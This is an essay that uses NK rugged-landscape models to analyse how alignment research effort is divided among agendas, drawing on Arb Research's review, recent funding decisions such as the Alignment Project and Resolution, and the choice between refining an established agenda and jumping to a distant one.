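# Rugged search landscapes and the allocation of effort across alignment research agendas

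## What is a rugged landscape, and how can it describe alignment research?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Researchers take very different approaches. Some train a model on human ratings of its answers, so that it learns to give answers people rate highly. Others write principles and train the model to follow them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network's internal signals represent, while people who build evaluations test only the model's behavior. A smaller group wants mathematical proofs that a system will stay within set bounds.

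Each of these is an agenda, meaning a research programme with its own problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer. The division of people, money and computing power among agendas is the field's portfolio. Nobody sets the portfolio as a whole; it results from many separate decisions by companies, funders, supervisors and students. Most of them face some version of the same choice between improving an approach that already works somewhat and trying a quite different one that may not work at all.

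The question is hard partly because the parts of an approach depend on each other. For example, a technique for reading a network's internals might be very useful after one kind of training and almost useless after another. If the parts were independent, researchers could find the best available approach by improving them one at a time. But when some parts work only together, working this way can leave a field at a point where every small change makes things worse, even though a much better approach exists.

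Landscape models describe this problem mathematically. A landscape consists of a set of possible approaches, a rule for which of them are neighbours, and a value for each approach, called its height. The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932 to describe evolution, with genotypes as the points and reproductive success as the height. For alignment, height would mean how much an approach would reduce the risk from advanced AI. A local peak is an approach that no single change improves, though a better one may exist further away. A landscape is rugged if the similarity in height between approaches fades quickly with distance, and rugged landscapes tend to have many local peaks.

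No one appears to have published a landscape model fitted to the alignment portfolio. Results about peaks and walks describe mathematical models, so applying them to alignment research is an inference that is only as good as the match between the models and the research.

### Building an NK landscape

The most widely used model of this kind has two adjustable numbers, N and K, and takes its name from them. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, worked out a theory of uphill walks by small changes, and Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, set out the version with adjustable ruggedness. In its simplest form the construction goes like this:

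1. Take N choices, each with two options, written 0 and 1. An approach is then a string of N digits, and there are 2^N of them. The distance between two approaches is the number of choices in which they differ, and neighbours differ in one.
2. For each choice, pick K of the other choices that affect it. K can be anything from 0 to N−1.
3. Give each choice a table of contributions. Its contribution depends on its own setting and on the settings of its K partners, so the table needs 2^(K+1) entries. Fill every entry with a random number between 0 and 1, and leave the numbers fixed from then on.
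4. To find the height of an approach, look up its N contributions and take their average.

Kauffman and Weinberger worked through a small example with N = 3 and K = 2. At 000 the three contributions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, for a height (their average) of 0.47. Switching the first choice to 1 changes all three contributions, to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, because each depends on every choice. The height rises to 0.83. With K = 0, the same switch would have changed only one contribution.

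Kauffman and Weinberger used random numbers because they reasoned that the effects of parts on each other are so complicated that random draws can capture their statistics. People who study the model know that this is a large simplification. Limic and Pemantle (2004), in *More Rigorous Results on the Kauffman-Levin Model of Evolution*, repeat a remark by Evans and Steinsaltz that "no one would mistake this abstract system for a realistic model" of genetic evolution. Evans and Steinsaltz still defended it as a model to understand before realistic ones, because it is easy to describe and has a lot of structure that the description doesn't reveal.

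### An example with three choices

Suppose an alignment approach consisted of three choices. The training signal is either human ratings (0) or written principles (1). Checking examines either the model's outputs (0) or its internals (1). Assurance, the grounds for trusting the finished system, comes from either tests (0) or proofs (1). The heights in the table are invented.

| Code | Training signal | Checking | Assurance | Height |
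|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | human ratings | outputs | tests | 0.40 |
| 100 | written principles | outputs | tests | 0.55 |
| 010 | human ratings | internals | tests | 0.45 |
| 001 | human ratings | outputs | proofs | 0.30 |
| 110 | written principles | internals | tests | 0.65 |
| 101 | written principles | outputs | proofs | 0.35 |
| 011 | human ratings | internals | proofs | 0.80 |
| 111 | written principles | internals | proofs | 0.50 |

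A field that starts at 000 and always makes the best single change switches first to written principles (0.55), then to checking internals (0.65). It stops there because going back to human ratings would give 0.45, going back to outputs 0.55, and moving on to proofs 0.50. The best approach, 011, is two changes away, and either change alone gives a lower value.

In this example, whether proofs help depends on what they are combined with. Adding them to human ratings and internal checks raises the height from 0.45 to 0.80, but adding them in any of the other three settings lowers it. At the starting point, 000, adding proofs is the worst available change. Researchers who tried proofs only there would have reasonable grounds for dropping them, even though the best approach includes proofs.

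The order of the steps matters too. If the field had started with internal checks, a smaller improvement than written principles, the best next step would have been proofs, and it would have reached 0.80. A field that picked at random among the available improvements at each step would reach 0.80 from 000 one time in four. If the field always takes the best change, four of the eight possible starting points lead to 110 and four lead to 011.

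### How many peaks, and how long the climb

When K = 0, the value of each option doesn't depend on the other choices. Each choice has a better and a worse option, so the only peak is the approach with the better option for every choice, and every improvement leads towards it. A random starting approach has the worse option for about half of its N choices, so the climb takes N/2 steps on average.

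At K = N−1, every contribution depends on every choice. Changing one choice redraws all the contributions, so the height of an approach is independent of the heights of its neighbours. *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* (Durrett and Limic, 2003) gives a short argument for the expected number of peaks. An approach has N neighbours, and it is a local peak if it is the highest of N+1 independent draws, which happens with probability 1/(N+1). There are 2^N approaches, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N+1). This is 2 out of 8 approaches for N = 3, and about 93 out of 1,024 for N = 10.

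Climbs are short because there are so many peaks. Kauffman and Levin estimated their length by tracking how the current approach ranks among all approaches. A climb starts at the very bottom, where every neighbour is an improvement, and moves to a random better one. On average, the new approach ranks halfway between the start and the top, so about half of its own neighbours are still better. After the next step a quarter are better, then an eighth. Improvements run out after about log2(N) steps, where N is the number of neighbours. That is a little over 3 steps for N = 10 and about 10 for N = 1,000. On a smooth landscape with 1,000 choices, the average climb would take 500 steps.

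The estimate is an upper bound on the average climb, and Kauffman and Levin's argument for it was heuristic. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, report a lower figure. The average for random uphill steps approaches the natural logarithm of N as N grows, or about 7 steps for N = 1,000. A searcher who always takes the best change stops after 1.72 steps on average, however large N becomes. Nowak and Krug calculate that on a fully random landscape the best-change rule ends higher on average than random uphill steps, even though it stops sooner. The trap in the three-choice example comes from those particular eight numbers, so it isn't a general argument against taking the best available improvement.

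Real problems presumably lie between the extremes, where most of the early evidence came from simulation. Kauffman and Weinberger ran 100 uphill walks, each on a new landscape, for a range of N and K values. The table gives their averages for N = 96 when each choice depends on its nearest neighbours in the string.

| K | Average height of the peak reached | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
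| 0 | 0.66 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 45.2 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 19.3 |
| 48 | 0.61 | 8.9 |
| 95 (fully random) | 0.58 | 5.1 |

An average approach in this model has height 0.5. The peaks reached at K = 2 are higher than the single peak at K = 0. A little dependence between choices helps because some combinations are better than anything independent parts could offer, and a climber can still find them. With a lot of dependence, the climber stops after a few steps, not far above average. Kauffman and Weinberger call this decline a complexity catastrophe. It occurs when K grows along with N. If K stays small, the height of the peaks changes little as N grows. At K = 2, the average was 0.70 for N = 8 and 0.71 for N = 96. For alignment, this suggests that adding more choices does less harm to step-by-step research than making every choice depend on every other.

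The number of peaks grows quickly with K. At N = 16, Kauffman and Weinberger found on average 26 peaks for K = 2, 184 for K = 4 and 1,109 for K = 8. For K = 15 they counted 4,370, somewhat more than the 3,855 the formula predicts, and could not explain the difference. Reia and Fontanari (2016), in *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes*, mapped a single landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 and found 296 peaks. The average local peak was 81 per cent as high as the highest peak, and the average approach was 60 per cent as high, so stopping at a typical local peak was much better than choosing at random but about a fifth below the best possible result.

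Individual landscapes can differ enormously from averages of this kind. Durrett and Limic simulated 1,000 landscapes with N = 96 and K = 1, and the number of peaks ranged from 128 to more than 30 million. Alignment research has only one landscape, so even someone who knew its N and K exactly would know rather little about how many peaks it has.

### Correlation and correlation length

Counting peaks requires knowing many more heights than measuring correlation does. The correlation at distance d is how well the height of one approach predicts the height of another that far away, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all. In the NK model, this correlation equals the expected share of contributions that stay the same between the two approaches, because each contribution that changes is replaced by a new random number.

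Kauffman, Lobo and MacReady (2001), in *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape*, a patent application about how firms look for better ways of making things, give a formula for this:

correlation at distance d = (1 − d/N) × (1 − K/(N−1))^d

A contribution stays the same if neither its own choice (the first factor) nor any of its K partners (the second factor) is among the d choices that changed. For N = 10, neighbours correlate at 0.7 when K = 2 and at 0.3 when K = 6.

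The formula is only approximate beyond neighbours, because it treats the changed choices as if the same one could be picked twice. The exact expression is C(N−K−1, d) / C(N, d), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Campos, Adami and Wilke derived it in *Optimal adaptive performance and delocalization in NK fitness landscapes*, and Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013) also give it in *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*. The two formulas agree for neighbours and diverge slowly as distance grows. With N = 10 and K = 2, the correlation at distance 3 is 0.33 by the approximation and 0.29 exactly, a gap too small to matter for rough reasoning about research.

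Correlation length summarises this in a single number, the distance beyond which knowing the value of one approach is little help in predicting the value of another. By a common convention, it is the distance at which the correlation has fallen to 1/e, or about 0.37. A quick estimate is −1/ln(r), where r is the correlation between neighbours. For N = 10, that gives 2.8 changes when K = 2 and 0.8 when K = 6. In the more rugged case, a single change takes a researcher past the correlation length, where experience with the old approach is no longer much of a guide.

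Kauffman and Levin illustrate the idea with the Alps. Someone who moves a metre sideways can roughly predict their new altitude, but they couldn't if they moved 50 kilometres. A long jump is a move that changes many choices at once and lands beyond the correlation length. Refinement is search by small changes to an existing approach. The best distance to search from the current approach depends on the correlation length and on how good that approach already is.

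Two landscapes can have the same correlations and still differ in how hard they are to search. Neidhart and colleagues point out that the correlations don't depend on which choices affect which, as long as each choice has K partners. The pattern of interactions does affect the number of peaks, though. For example, nine choices with K = 2 could form three blocks of three, with choices interacting only within their block. Each block is a small random landscape with 2 expected peaks, so the whole landscape has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 expected peaks. Researchers could give each block to a separate team and combine the results. Other patterns with the same K can't be divided this way. Nowak and Krug found that the arrangement of peaks across the landscape was particularly sensitive to the pattern. So it would help to know which alignment choices interact, as well as how many do.

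When ruggedness is low (small K), the highest peaks also lie near one another, in what Kauffman called a Massif Central. Durrett and Limic simulated a landscape with 256 choices and K = 1. It had about 70 trillion local peaks, typically 40 to 75 changes away from the highest one, whereas two random approaches would differ in about 128 choices. A fairly good approach on such a landscape is a clue to where better ones are, but less so as K rises, because the peaks cluster less.

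### What the model leaves out

Researchers have already used this model to study deliberate human search. In 2016, Reia and Fontanari described it as particularly popular in research on organisations and management. Kauffman and colleagues describe a firm's production method as a recipe of N operations, each in one of several states, such as moving goods by conveyor belt or by forklift. A recipe's efficiency is its height on the landscape, and K is the number of other operations that affect each one.

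In alignment research, a choice in the model corresponds to a decision that any approach has to make, such as the source of the training signal. An approach is one complete set of decisions, and an agenda is better thought of as a group of nearby approaches that share their main commitments. K is the number of other decisions that affect whether a given decision helps. A step uphill is a research project that improves an approach by changing one decision.

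Some of the mismatches are easy to fix. For example, alignment choices aren't binary, since a developer can mix human ratings with written principles or use neither. Kauffman and Levin extended their results to any number of options, and the general picture stays the same except that there are more peaks. With N choices and B options for each, an approach has (B−1)N neighbours, and a fully random landscape has B^N/((B−1)N+1) expected peaks. For ten choices, that is about 2,800 peaks with three options each, compared with 93 with two.

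It is less clear what counts as one change. In the model, a switch from outputs to internals is the same size of step as a switch from tests to proofs, although the second might call for people with different training. Kauffman and Levin stress that the shape of the landscape depends on which options count as neighbours. If a searcher can try every change to one or two choices before settling, the expected number of peaks for N = 10 on a fully random landscape falls from 93 to about 18. In the three-choice example, 110 is no longer a trap. Whether a field is stuck therefore depends partly on how large a change its members can try.

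A more serious difficulty is that nobody has the list of choices in alignment. Kauffman and colleagues assume that nature gives N and the number of interactions, but part of alignment research is discovering that there was a choice to make. A new choice doubles the number of approaches and gives every old one an extra neighbour, so an old peak may no longer be a peak. Suppose the old heights stay the same and the new ones are drawn at random. In a fully random landscape with three choices, adding a fourth would then give an existing peak a higher neighbour one time in five. A field stuck on a peak can therefore leave it by noticing a new option as well as by jumping, which a model with a fixed N cannot represent.

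Without the list, we can't determine K directly either. Kauffman and Weinberger chose a K of about 40 for antibodies because it made the length of the model's walks match the number of mutations biologists had observed. It is unclear whether alignment research offers comparable data.

Kauffman and Levin warned that real landscapes change with the environment, and that a genotype's value can depend on how common it is and on what other species are doing. Both warnings apply to alignment. An approach that suits today's models may fail on their successors. Agendas can also support each other. For example, a tool for reading a model's internals may be worth more when another team has trained a model with a hidden flaw for it to find. In the basic landscape model, an approach's height doesn't depend on what anyone else is working on, and a community does as well as the best approach it has found.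 But protection against advanced AI could well come from several agendas at once, none of them sufficient alone, in which case the value of the best single approach would be a poor measure of the portfolio's value.

The landscape model fits alignment research least well on height. The firm in the technology model can pay to sample an untried recipe and compare its efficiency with that of the recipe it already has. An alignment researcher who tries an approach might get a test score, a failure rate in an experiment or the opinion of colleagues, but must still judge how much the approach would reduce the risk from AI systems that don't exist yet.

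Small random errors in such measures may do little damage, and could even move a field off a low peak by accident, but bias is worse. Suppose researchers in the three-choice example measure success with tests, and this overstates the success of every approach that relies on tests by 0.2. The lower peak, 110, then appears to score 0.85, while the best approach still shows its true 0.80, so even someone who tried all eight approaches would pick the wrong one.

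## How is alignment effort divided among agendas now?

There are several lists of alignment agendas, though nobody has a full list of the choices that make up an alignment approach. The most detailed list of agendas is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by Arb Research, a small research consultancy. The review, the third in an annual series, sorts about 800 papers and posts, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025, into about 70 agendas. For most agendas, it explains how success would make AI safer, names some of the people and funders involved, and estimates the number of full-time researchers.

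Arb Research itself calls the review shallow. Its staff weren't specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. They used only public information and left out work on policy and on the misuse of AI. They asked about 60 people in the field to check drafts, but some mistakes remained. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that the three paper titles listed there didn't exist, probably because a language model had made them up. Arb Research has since corrected them. Some of the staffing estimates are ranges as wide as 10 to 100, so they can show that one agenda is much bigger than another but little else.

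There doesn't appear to be a 2026 edition yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is the closest thing from this year, but it sets out what researchers should work on rather than what they are working on.

### The main families of agenda

Arb Research groups the agendas into seven families. The estimates in the table are for some of the agendas in each.

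| Family | How the work should reduce risk | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Researchers shape or restrict a model's behavior, mostly without needing to understand its internals. | Iterative alignment over 500; safeguards over 100; control 5–50 |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | Researchers work out what happens inside a model, so that they can predict, check or change what it does. | Reverse engineering 100–200; sparse coding 50–100 |
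| Safety by construction | Researchers design systems that come with guarantees, or that have no goals of their own. | Guaranteed-safe AI 10–100; Scientist AI 1–10 |
| Make AI solve it | Researchers use AI systems to supervise or explain other AI systems. | AI explanations of AIs 15–30; weak-to-strong generalization 2–20 |
| Theory | Mathematicians and philosophers work out what an aligned system would be and which methods would still work on very capable ones. | Heuristic explanations 1–10; learning-theoretic agenda 3 |
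| Multi-agent first | Researchers study many AI systems and people together, since a system that is safe alone may not be safe in a group. | Between 5 and 15 for each agenda |
| Evals | Testers measure dangerous abilities and tendencies, so that developers and regulators know when to act. | Capability evals over 100; scheming evals 30–60 |

Iterative alignment, the largest agenda, means adjusting a model based on its outputs, for example by training it on human ratings. Safeguards are filters and monitors around a model. Control means getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Sparse coding splits a network's internal activity into simpler parts, which researchers hope will match recognisable concepts.

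Effort is divided very unevenly. Adding up the highest estimate for each agenda that has one gives 73 people for the theory family and 65 for the multi-agent family. Iterative alignment has more than three times as many people as both families combined. Agent foundations, a theory agenda about the nature of goals and decisions, has no estimate, but it would have to be enormous to make the division much more even.

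Adding up the headcounts for each agenda would overstate the size of the field, because one person can appear under several agendas. Arb Research lists the same ten names, and the same 30 to 60 researchers, under both "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability".

### Recent funding decisions

Arb Research doesn't collect funding totals, so the best evidence on money comes from funders and the organisations they support. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new backers have since increased it to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

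UK AISI set up the fund mainly because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. It also thinks progress will need people from many disciplines, and the grants reflect this. A team led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The non-profit LawZero is building Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

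OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that AI developers are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. It also thinks a breakthrough could change the alignment problem so much that today's dominant methods stop being useful, and the field would then need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outside. In landscape terms, this is an argument for paying some people to work beyond the correlation length of the company's own approach. OpenAI left the choice of projects to the existing selection process, which makes the money more likely to fund research different from what the company would have done itself.

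Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder previously called Open Philanthropy, granted $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that launched as Sequent. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the base grant alone is about three times the whole Alignment Project fund. Coefficient Giving made the decision six weeks after the first conversation.

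Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. Resolution said at its launch that it considers most of the AI companies' methods reactive, meaning that they work but give little insight into when they will fail. It wants good reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and to use AI heavily for both mathematics and experiments. Its focus on theory and its reliance on automation support each other, because AI systems make research mistakes that are hard to catch, and trying to prove a result gives researchers a way to catch them besides running more experiments. Even so, Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time.

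Part of Resolution's case amounts to a claim that the landscape is rugged. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right. Game theory might show that honesty is the winning strategy, but that doesn't help if training never leads the systems to it, and whether it does is a question for learning theory. So the value of work on debate depends on choices that another group studies. K represents this kind of dependence in the NK model. Resolution wants these groups in one organisation because separate ones might exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence may be a few years away. Its examples are plausible, but they show only that some interactions exist, not that K is high.

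Resolution also admits that a large organisation has drawbacks. It will recruit from a small pool of experienced researchers whom other new groups need, and it doesn't plan to train beginners. It intends to let each research director choose a direction and hire for it, to keep its approaches varied.

### How much depends on a few funders

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the organization's own totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. There is no reliable total for the whole field, so we can't say what share comes from Coefficient Giving.

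The funder lists in Arb Research's review, which Coefficient Giving paid for, give a rougher view. Of the 62 agenda entries with funding information, 26 list Coefficient Giving or Open Philanthropy, 41 list AI companies, and ten list neither. A listing doesn't indicate how much a funder gave, and a company may appear because a few of its employees wrote papers on the subject. Still, most agendas seem to depend at least partly on one philanthropic funder or on the companies whose products the research is meant to make safe.

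Safety staff made up less than 5 per cent of all staff at each of the five large AI developers that Arb Research compared, and less than 1 per cent at one of them. But these companies are big and the rest of the field is small, so their choices strongly affect the portfolio of agendas. Most of the industry funds iterative alignment, and most of the large developers fund safeguards. Resolution believes that safety research inside the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". It has an obvious interest in saying so, though the staffing estimates are consistent with its claim.

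Companies also influence what outsiders do. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists problems that its alignment staff consider important, many of which the company lacks the capacity to work on. The list probably helps outside researchers avoid useless projects, but it might also make their work more like the work done inside companies, since it starts from what AI developers would find useful. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on models that anyone can download. The grants are credits for the company's model-training service, so a researcher who accepts one has already decided to study such models by training them.

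Even funders with separate budgets may rely on the same people's judgement. Several of Resolution's founders came from the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, and Resolution now has a small budget for its own grants. The Alignment Project lists 16 backers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and one of its advisers runs Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. These ties are not improper in a small field, but counting funders can overstate the number of independent decisions.

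A fall in the value of AI companies could also hit several funders at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected a large increase in American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects, without giving figures, that several of the main individual donors also have much of their wealth tied to AI. A commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

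### What nobody can count

The biggest gap in the data is spending inside companies. The nearest figure in Arb Research's review is £1.3 billion for all of Google DeepMind in 2024, which leaves out most computing costs. Even with full accounts, it would be hard to separate alignment from ordinary product work. The people who do iterative alignment are mostly the teams that turn a raw model into a usable product, which is why Arb Research says only that there are over 500 of them "in some sense".

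Philanthropic funding is easier to track, but some of it isn't visible. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, uses Coefficient Giving's public grants because its compiler doesn't know the total of the others.

Abandoned work is even less well documented. Arb Research's "Graveyard" section for inactive agendas has only two entries. It lists three more organisations separately because they are active but published nothing relevant during the year. Two inactive agendas to about 70 active ones would be unusually few failures for research on an unsolved problem, so most failures are probably missing. Braun (2026), an interpretability researcher, planned a list of ambitious safety projects that hadn't worked out, but gave up because deciding what to include would have taken too much analysis (*Dan Braun's Shortform*). Braun also thinks that jobs and grants favour less ambitious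 work. If so, the missing failures would include many of the long jumps, and the published record would reveal little about how often long jumps fail.

Agendas also change their names and boundaries. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research changed its main division from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box" work, and split and merged many entries. An agenda that disappears from one edition to the next may therefore be continuing under another heading. The number of links is also a poor measure of growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because Arb Research searched more thoroughly. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year.

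### Why a count of agendas overstates variety

Agendas that share an assumption can all fail together if it is false, so a count of seventy agendas can overstate their variety. The online version of the review has separate entries for inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general) and steering (adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs). Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) give the same rationale, word for word. That rationale assumes, among other things, that models will learn roughly human concepts and that a model won't manage to deceive people the first time it tries.

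The wording comes from Arb Research's general description of iterative alignment, a family of six entries. It therefore reflects how the reviewers understood the family, and some of the researchers would no doubt reject parts of it. Even so, six entries that share one rationale shouldn't count as six independent chances of success.

When agendas depend on the same assumption, the chance that at least one works can be much lower. Suppose there are six agendas, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 per cent. Now suppose all six need an assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is true, each has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Each agenda still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the probability that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^6), or just under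 20 per cent, about the same as for two independent agendas. Adding more agendas that need the same assumption could never raise it above 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the agendas by which of 13 problems they could help to solve, using a 2023 list that reflects one view of the field. It counts 29 agendas for the problem that a model's goals may not carry over correctly to new situations, and 26 for the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its supervisors. It counts none for the problem that a plan good enough to prevent catastrophe might be too complex for people to check. An empty category might be a gap in the portfolio. A crowded one isn't necessarily wasteful, because agendas that work on the same problem can rest on different assumptions. For example, lie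 detectors and mathematical guarantees could both help with deceptive systems, but they would fail for different reasons.

The table classifies six agendas by the choices they make, as in the three-choice example. This is one way to look for real variety. The classification is a judgement based on Arb Research's descriptions.

| Agenda | When the method acts | What researchers rely on | Does it allow for a model that works against them? |
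|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | During training | Behavior | No |
| Steering | After training | Internals | No |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning) | After training | Behavior | Yes |
| Control | After training | Behavior | Yes |
| Reverse engineering | After training | Internals | Yes |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a training process becomes safe with enough resources) | During training | Proofs | Yes |

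In this classification, chain-of-thought monitoring and control are the same approach, and steering is one change away from reverse engineering, although Arb Research puts those two in different families. A fourth column could easily change these results. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is really doing, but control can use other kinds of monitoring, so a column for that assumption would separate them.

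The number of columns in which two agendas differ is also a poor guide to whether they would fail together. Inoculation prompting differs from both steering and control in two of the three columns. But if advanced models turn out to work against their developers, inoculation prompting and steering would both be likely to fail, while control is meant for that case.

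## When does refining an established agenda beat jumping to a new one?

Agendas that share an assumption can fail together, which is a reason for some researchers to leave them and try something distant. But researchers who jump give up much of what they know about their current approach, and most distant approaches will be worse. Refinement can also produce improvements for years before it reaches a local peak, so a field that jumps too early could miss many of them.

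Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (2000), in *Optimal search on a technology landscape*, studied this choice for a firm seeking a more efficient production recipe. They asked how many parts of the recipe the firm should change at once. The answer depends on how good the current recipe is, how quickly the correlation between recipes' efficiencies fades as the recipes become less alike, and how much a trial costs.

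### What a trial is worth at each distance

Kauffman and colleagues set out the full model in their patent application. The firm chooses a distance d and samples one recipe that differs from its own in d operations, at a cost proportional to d. It adopts the new recipe if it is more efficient and otherwise keeps the old one, so the firm loses only the cost of the search when a trial fails.

The model measures height in standard deviations above or below the average of the whole landscape. A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and in a bell curve about one value in six lies more than one standard deviation above the average. Suppose the current approach has height z on this scale, and the correlation at distance d is r. Heights at that distance then follow a bell curve with:

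average = r × z

standard deviation = √(1 − r²)

Close to the current approach, r is near 1, so the alternatives are all about as good as it is. Far away, r is near 0, so the alternatives are average on the whole, but some are much better or much worse. Moving farther from a good approach therefore means accepting a lower average in return for more variation, whereas moving farther from a poor one raises both.

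The table applies these formulas to a landscape where neighbours correlate at 0.9 and each further change multiplies the correlation by 0.9, an approximation that Kauffman and colleagues also use. It gives the expected improvement from one trial, in standard deviations, before subtracting the cost. Trials that turn out worse count as zero because the searcher discards them.

| Changes made at once | From an average approach | From 1 standard deviation above average | From 2 standard deviations above average |
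|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

From an average approach, making more changes always helps, though not by much after about ten. From one standard deviation above average, about four changes is best. From two standard deviations above, a trial of 20 changes is worth less than a fifth as much as a trial of one.

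These distances are shorter when the effort of searching is counted. If each change takes effort worth 0.01 standard deviations, the best distance is about seven changes from an average approach and two from an approach one standard deviation above average.

Kauffman and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop. Each distance has a reservation price, the current height at which the expected gain from a trial there just covers its cost. The firm should search at the distance with the highest reservation price, and stop once its height is above all of them. They call this Pandora's rule and cite the economist Martin Weitzman for the proof. Weitzman's proof was about boxes whose contents don't depend on each other, whereas on a landscape every successful trial changes the likely results at each distance. So it is safer to use the rule to choose the next trial than to plan the whole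 search.

Kauffman and colleagues also simulated landscapes with 100 choices. From each starting point, they sampled 5,000 approaches at every distance from 1 to 100 and calculated the height one standard deviation above each sample's average. They reasoned that a firm would reach roughly this height by trying six approaches at that distance and keeping the best.

| Starting height | Interdependence 1 | Interdependence 5 | Interdependence 11 |
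|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.35 (poor) | Far away | Far away | Far away |
| About 0.50 (average) | About 50 changes | About 5 changes | Fewer still |
| About 0.70 (good) | Very close | Very close | Very close |

The good starting point in these simulations had a height of 0.70. With 100 choices, heights cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so this is about seven standard deviations above average. It is also roughly as high as the peaks that Kauffman and Weinberger's uphill walks reached with 96 choices. A firm starting there has little to gain from trying a random distant recipe.

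Economists had usually treated a search for better technology as draws from a fixed set of possibilities, regardless of what the firm already does. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, showed that this model is a limiting case of search on a landscape. The landscape model also explains why search becomes less productive over time, and it does so without assuming that every draw comes from the same distribution.

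Kauffman and colleagues draw a historical parallel with bicycles and aircraft, whose early designs varied wildly before engineers turned to improving details. They cite Dyson's estimate that people flew thousands of different aircraft designs in the 1920s and 1930s, and that modern aviation grew out of the few hundred that lasted. This fits the model, but the same pattern could arise if manufacturers simply copied whatever sold best.

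Nobody knows z for an alignment agenda. The model's average covers every possible combination of choices, including many that no researcher would seriously consider, so an agenda that has survived some testing is probably above average. This favours refinement, but even an agenda far above average might not be good enough to make advanced AI safe.

### A shortcut for the best distance

Kauffman and colleagues find the best distance mostly by numerical calculation. A simpler rule follows from their two formulas, although they don't give it themselves. Take the height one standard deviation above the average at each distance, as in their simulations:

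r × z + √(1 − r²)

If z is positive, this is greatest when

r = z / √(1 + z²)

If z is zero or negative, the best r is 0, so the searcher should go beyond the correlation length. For an approach one standard deviation above average, the best r is 0.71. If neighbours correlate at 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.71 after about 3.3 changes. For an approach two standard deviations above average, the best r is 0.89 and the best distance is 1.1 changes. These distances are close to those in the table of expected improvements, which didn't rely on the shortcut.

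The formula also shows that returns shrink as the current approach improves. At the best distance, the height one standard deviation above expectation is √(1 + z²), an improvement of √(1 + z²) − z. This improvement is 1 for an average approach (z = 0), 0.41 at z = 1 and 0.24 at z = 2.

Someone who can run many trials before choosing should search further away, because the best of many trials benefits more from variation. The best of 100 trials will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, instead of one standard deviation. Starting from z = 1, this raises the best search distance from about three changes to about nine.

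The shortcut doesn't match every simulation. For an exactly average start, it gives the largest possible number of changes, while Kauffman and colleagues report about 5 at their middle level of interdependence. This is probably because a start "near 0.50" could be noticeably above average when the standard deviation is only 0.03. At 0.53, the shortcut gives 5 or 6 changes for K = 5.

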